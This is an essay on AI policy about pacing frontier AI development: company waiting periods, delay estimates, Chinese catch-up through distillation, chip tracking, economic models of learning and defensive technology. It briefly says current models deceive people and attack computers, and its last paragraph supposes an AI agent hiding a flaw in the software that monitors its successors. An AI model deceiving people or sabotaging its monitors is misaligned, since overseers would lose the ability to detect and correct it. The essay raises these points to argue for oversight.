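A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said in writing that their caution depends on what others do. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses criticisms of the new version, including that it drops the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

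Anthropic's recent delays show that a company can still take some steps alone, but only small ones. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and one reason he gives for a law is that voluntary promises don't bind every company.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about seven months behind American companies, or nine counting the months that American companies keep their best models to themselves. They are this close partly because they learn from American models, for instance by training on those models' answers (*distillation*). The Institute for Progress estimates that the American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases half of that lead.

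Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy if American ones slowed down. Suppose American companies start seven months ahead and halve their speed. If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, they catch up after 14 months, when the best models are seven months behind where they would have been without the slowdown. If Chinese companies slow to three-quarters speed because they have less to copy, they catch up after 28 months, and the best models are 14 months behind.

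So a limit can gain time without binding every company, but how much time depends on how far ahead the bound companies are and how much the others rely on them. ChinaTalk's writer concludes that restricting American companies would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it. The evidence on distillation is scarce, though, and Chinese researchers might respond by relying more on their own ideas. Open models also limit the time gained, since the best of them have been less than a year behind the leading models.

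A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, and the early signs were poor. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty would fail anyway, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That record is better than it sounds, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. But Free Beacon is probably right that American military protection explains much of the restraint, and an AI model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

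An agreement would also be easier to enforce now than later. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of those chips are in large data centres that inspectors could find. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He thinks they could fairly easily reverse some, such as a refusal to accept inspections. It would be difficult to track chips again once they had spread, and almost impossible to undo a discovery that let people train dangerous models on a few chips. Governments could keep some of their options open by recording where the chips are now, without deciding whether to slow AI down.

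### How much time would the waits gain?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, offers a simple estimate. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, Anthropic can carry on with its previous model, so the gain is smaller. If research with the old model runs at a share s of its speed with the new one, then n waits of w days gain

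G = n × w × (1 − s)

With s at 0.8, six waits of 14 days delay a company by 17 days in total, and six waits of 75 days delay it by 90. With s at 0.5, the delays are 42 and 225 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when s is low, meaning each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are the middle values of wide ranges:

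| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

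Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on this estimate even the wait he wants required by law would gain less than half a year. He could answer that an agency could extend the wait, and that he also supports a power to block dangerous models. Still, anyone who accepts his argument for an extra year should ask for more than 90 days.

Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than limit individual models, because companies that only stop training large models keep discovering better methods and can jump ahead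 when the limit ends.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying this. But Anthropic's closest rivals are at most a few months behind, so if it stopped alone, the delay would be no longer than that. His proposal would have to work mainly by alarming politicians and the public into stopping the other companies. That might happen, but Anthropic would lose most of its influence over how its rivals build AI.

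### Learning while waiting

Freezing AI work can postpone the point where it reaches the limit by longer than the freeze lasts. If the company in the earlier example freezes its AI work for six weeks while oversight keeps growing at 4% a month, the work reaches the limit after 11.7 months instead of 9.1, a gain of more than two and a half months. If oversight doesn't grow during the freeze, the company gains only the six weeks.

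Anthropic moved staff to safety work and repaired thousands of security flaws. Mathur adds that before Anthropic adopts major changes in training methods, it now examines whether they would make models harder to monitor. This check is useful because some capability improvements directly reduce oversight capacity. But Anthropic could have done all of this without postponing a training run, and it has published no measure of how much its oversight improved in the six weeks.

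Economists disagree about whether delay helps people to learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a technology that industries can adopt one after another and that may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries can't switch back. In their model, people learn over time how dangerous the technology is, so the best course is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

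Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that regulators may learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI. In that case, restricting use also slows learning, and faster adoption may be better, especially if people can later stop using the technology.

The size of the first harm largely decides which model applies. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A company with 10,000 uses a day will take 100 days on average to see it, while one with a million uses will see it in about a day. If the fault costs a customer $1,000, it's better to find it quickly and fix it, as Gans recommends. If it helps someone release a deadly virus, the company discovers the fault only through the disaster, and Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes more sense.

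Both models deal with how widely people use a technology, whereas Amodei and Pachocki want to limit how quickly companies develop stronger versions. Under such a limit, millions of people could keep using existing AI systems, and researchers could keep learning from those systems' mistakes. This answers much of Gans's objection, as long as today's systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones for any of those lessons to apply.

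Amodei thinks researchers could now make good use of a pause. He thinks one in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or attack computers in any significant way. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers have something to work on. Stein-Perlman doubts that this will be enough, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he's right, researchers could use a delay well and still have no good reason to end it.

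### Who would control the limit?

Some critics worry more about the people enforcing a limit than about AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never discusses the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep out small ones.

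Tech Trenches makes a similar point about cost. A company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can easily pay for government tests and a resident evaluator, while a small competitor trying to catch up would have to pay for them from a much smaller budget. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most small companies would never face them, but the few that might challenge Anthropic would.

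Leaving AI development without a limit also risks concentrating power. If one company automated AI research first and nobody could make it wait, its managers might end up with more power than any regulator. Lifland accepts that governments will have to make disputed judgements about which models to block, but still prefers this to letting companies judge their own products. A law could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court.

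But too many safeguards against abuse can make the power useless. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Officials could rarely prove such a risk for a model that nobody had finished testing. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because it applies even when no one can show that a particular model is dangerous.

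Anthropic's voluntary limits have the opposite weakness, since nobody outside the company can check them. Outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining and won't see the day it starts. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic is unlikely to have simply invented the delay of more than a month, because the company mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait has no such backing, but Anthropic could let its resident evaluators inspect a record of every task that used the new model during those two weeks and publish what they find.

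### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Cleaner indoor air would make it harder for any new airborne disease to spread, for example, and software with mathematically proven security would be harder for AI to break into. This approach avoids several problems with limits, because a city can install air filters without measuring anyone's perplexity, getting China's agreement or trusting an agency with power over AI companies.

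Fist and colleagues take a similar approach to policy. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend measures that would be worth having either way. These include technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI, more expertise in government, and tools that would let countries verify one another's promises if they later decided to slow down.

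But defences also take time to build, and a limit on AI could give people more time. Buterin himself doesn't rely on defences alone. In a 2025 essay he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, and Häggström counts him among the supporters of stopping unilaterally.

Public defences also do little against a model that causes harm inside the company that trained it. If an AI agent hides a flaw in the software that monitors its successors, neither air filters nor better hospital computers will reveal it. Only the company's own monitors and evaluators could find it, and they need enough time to look before the next model starts work.
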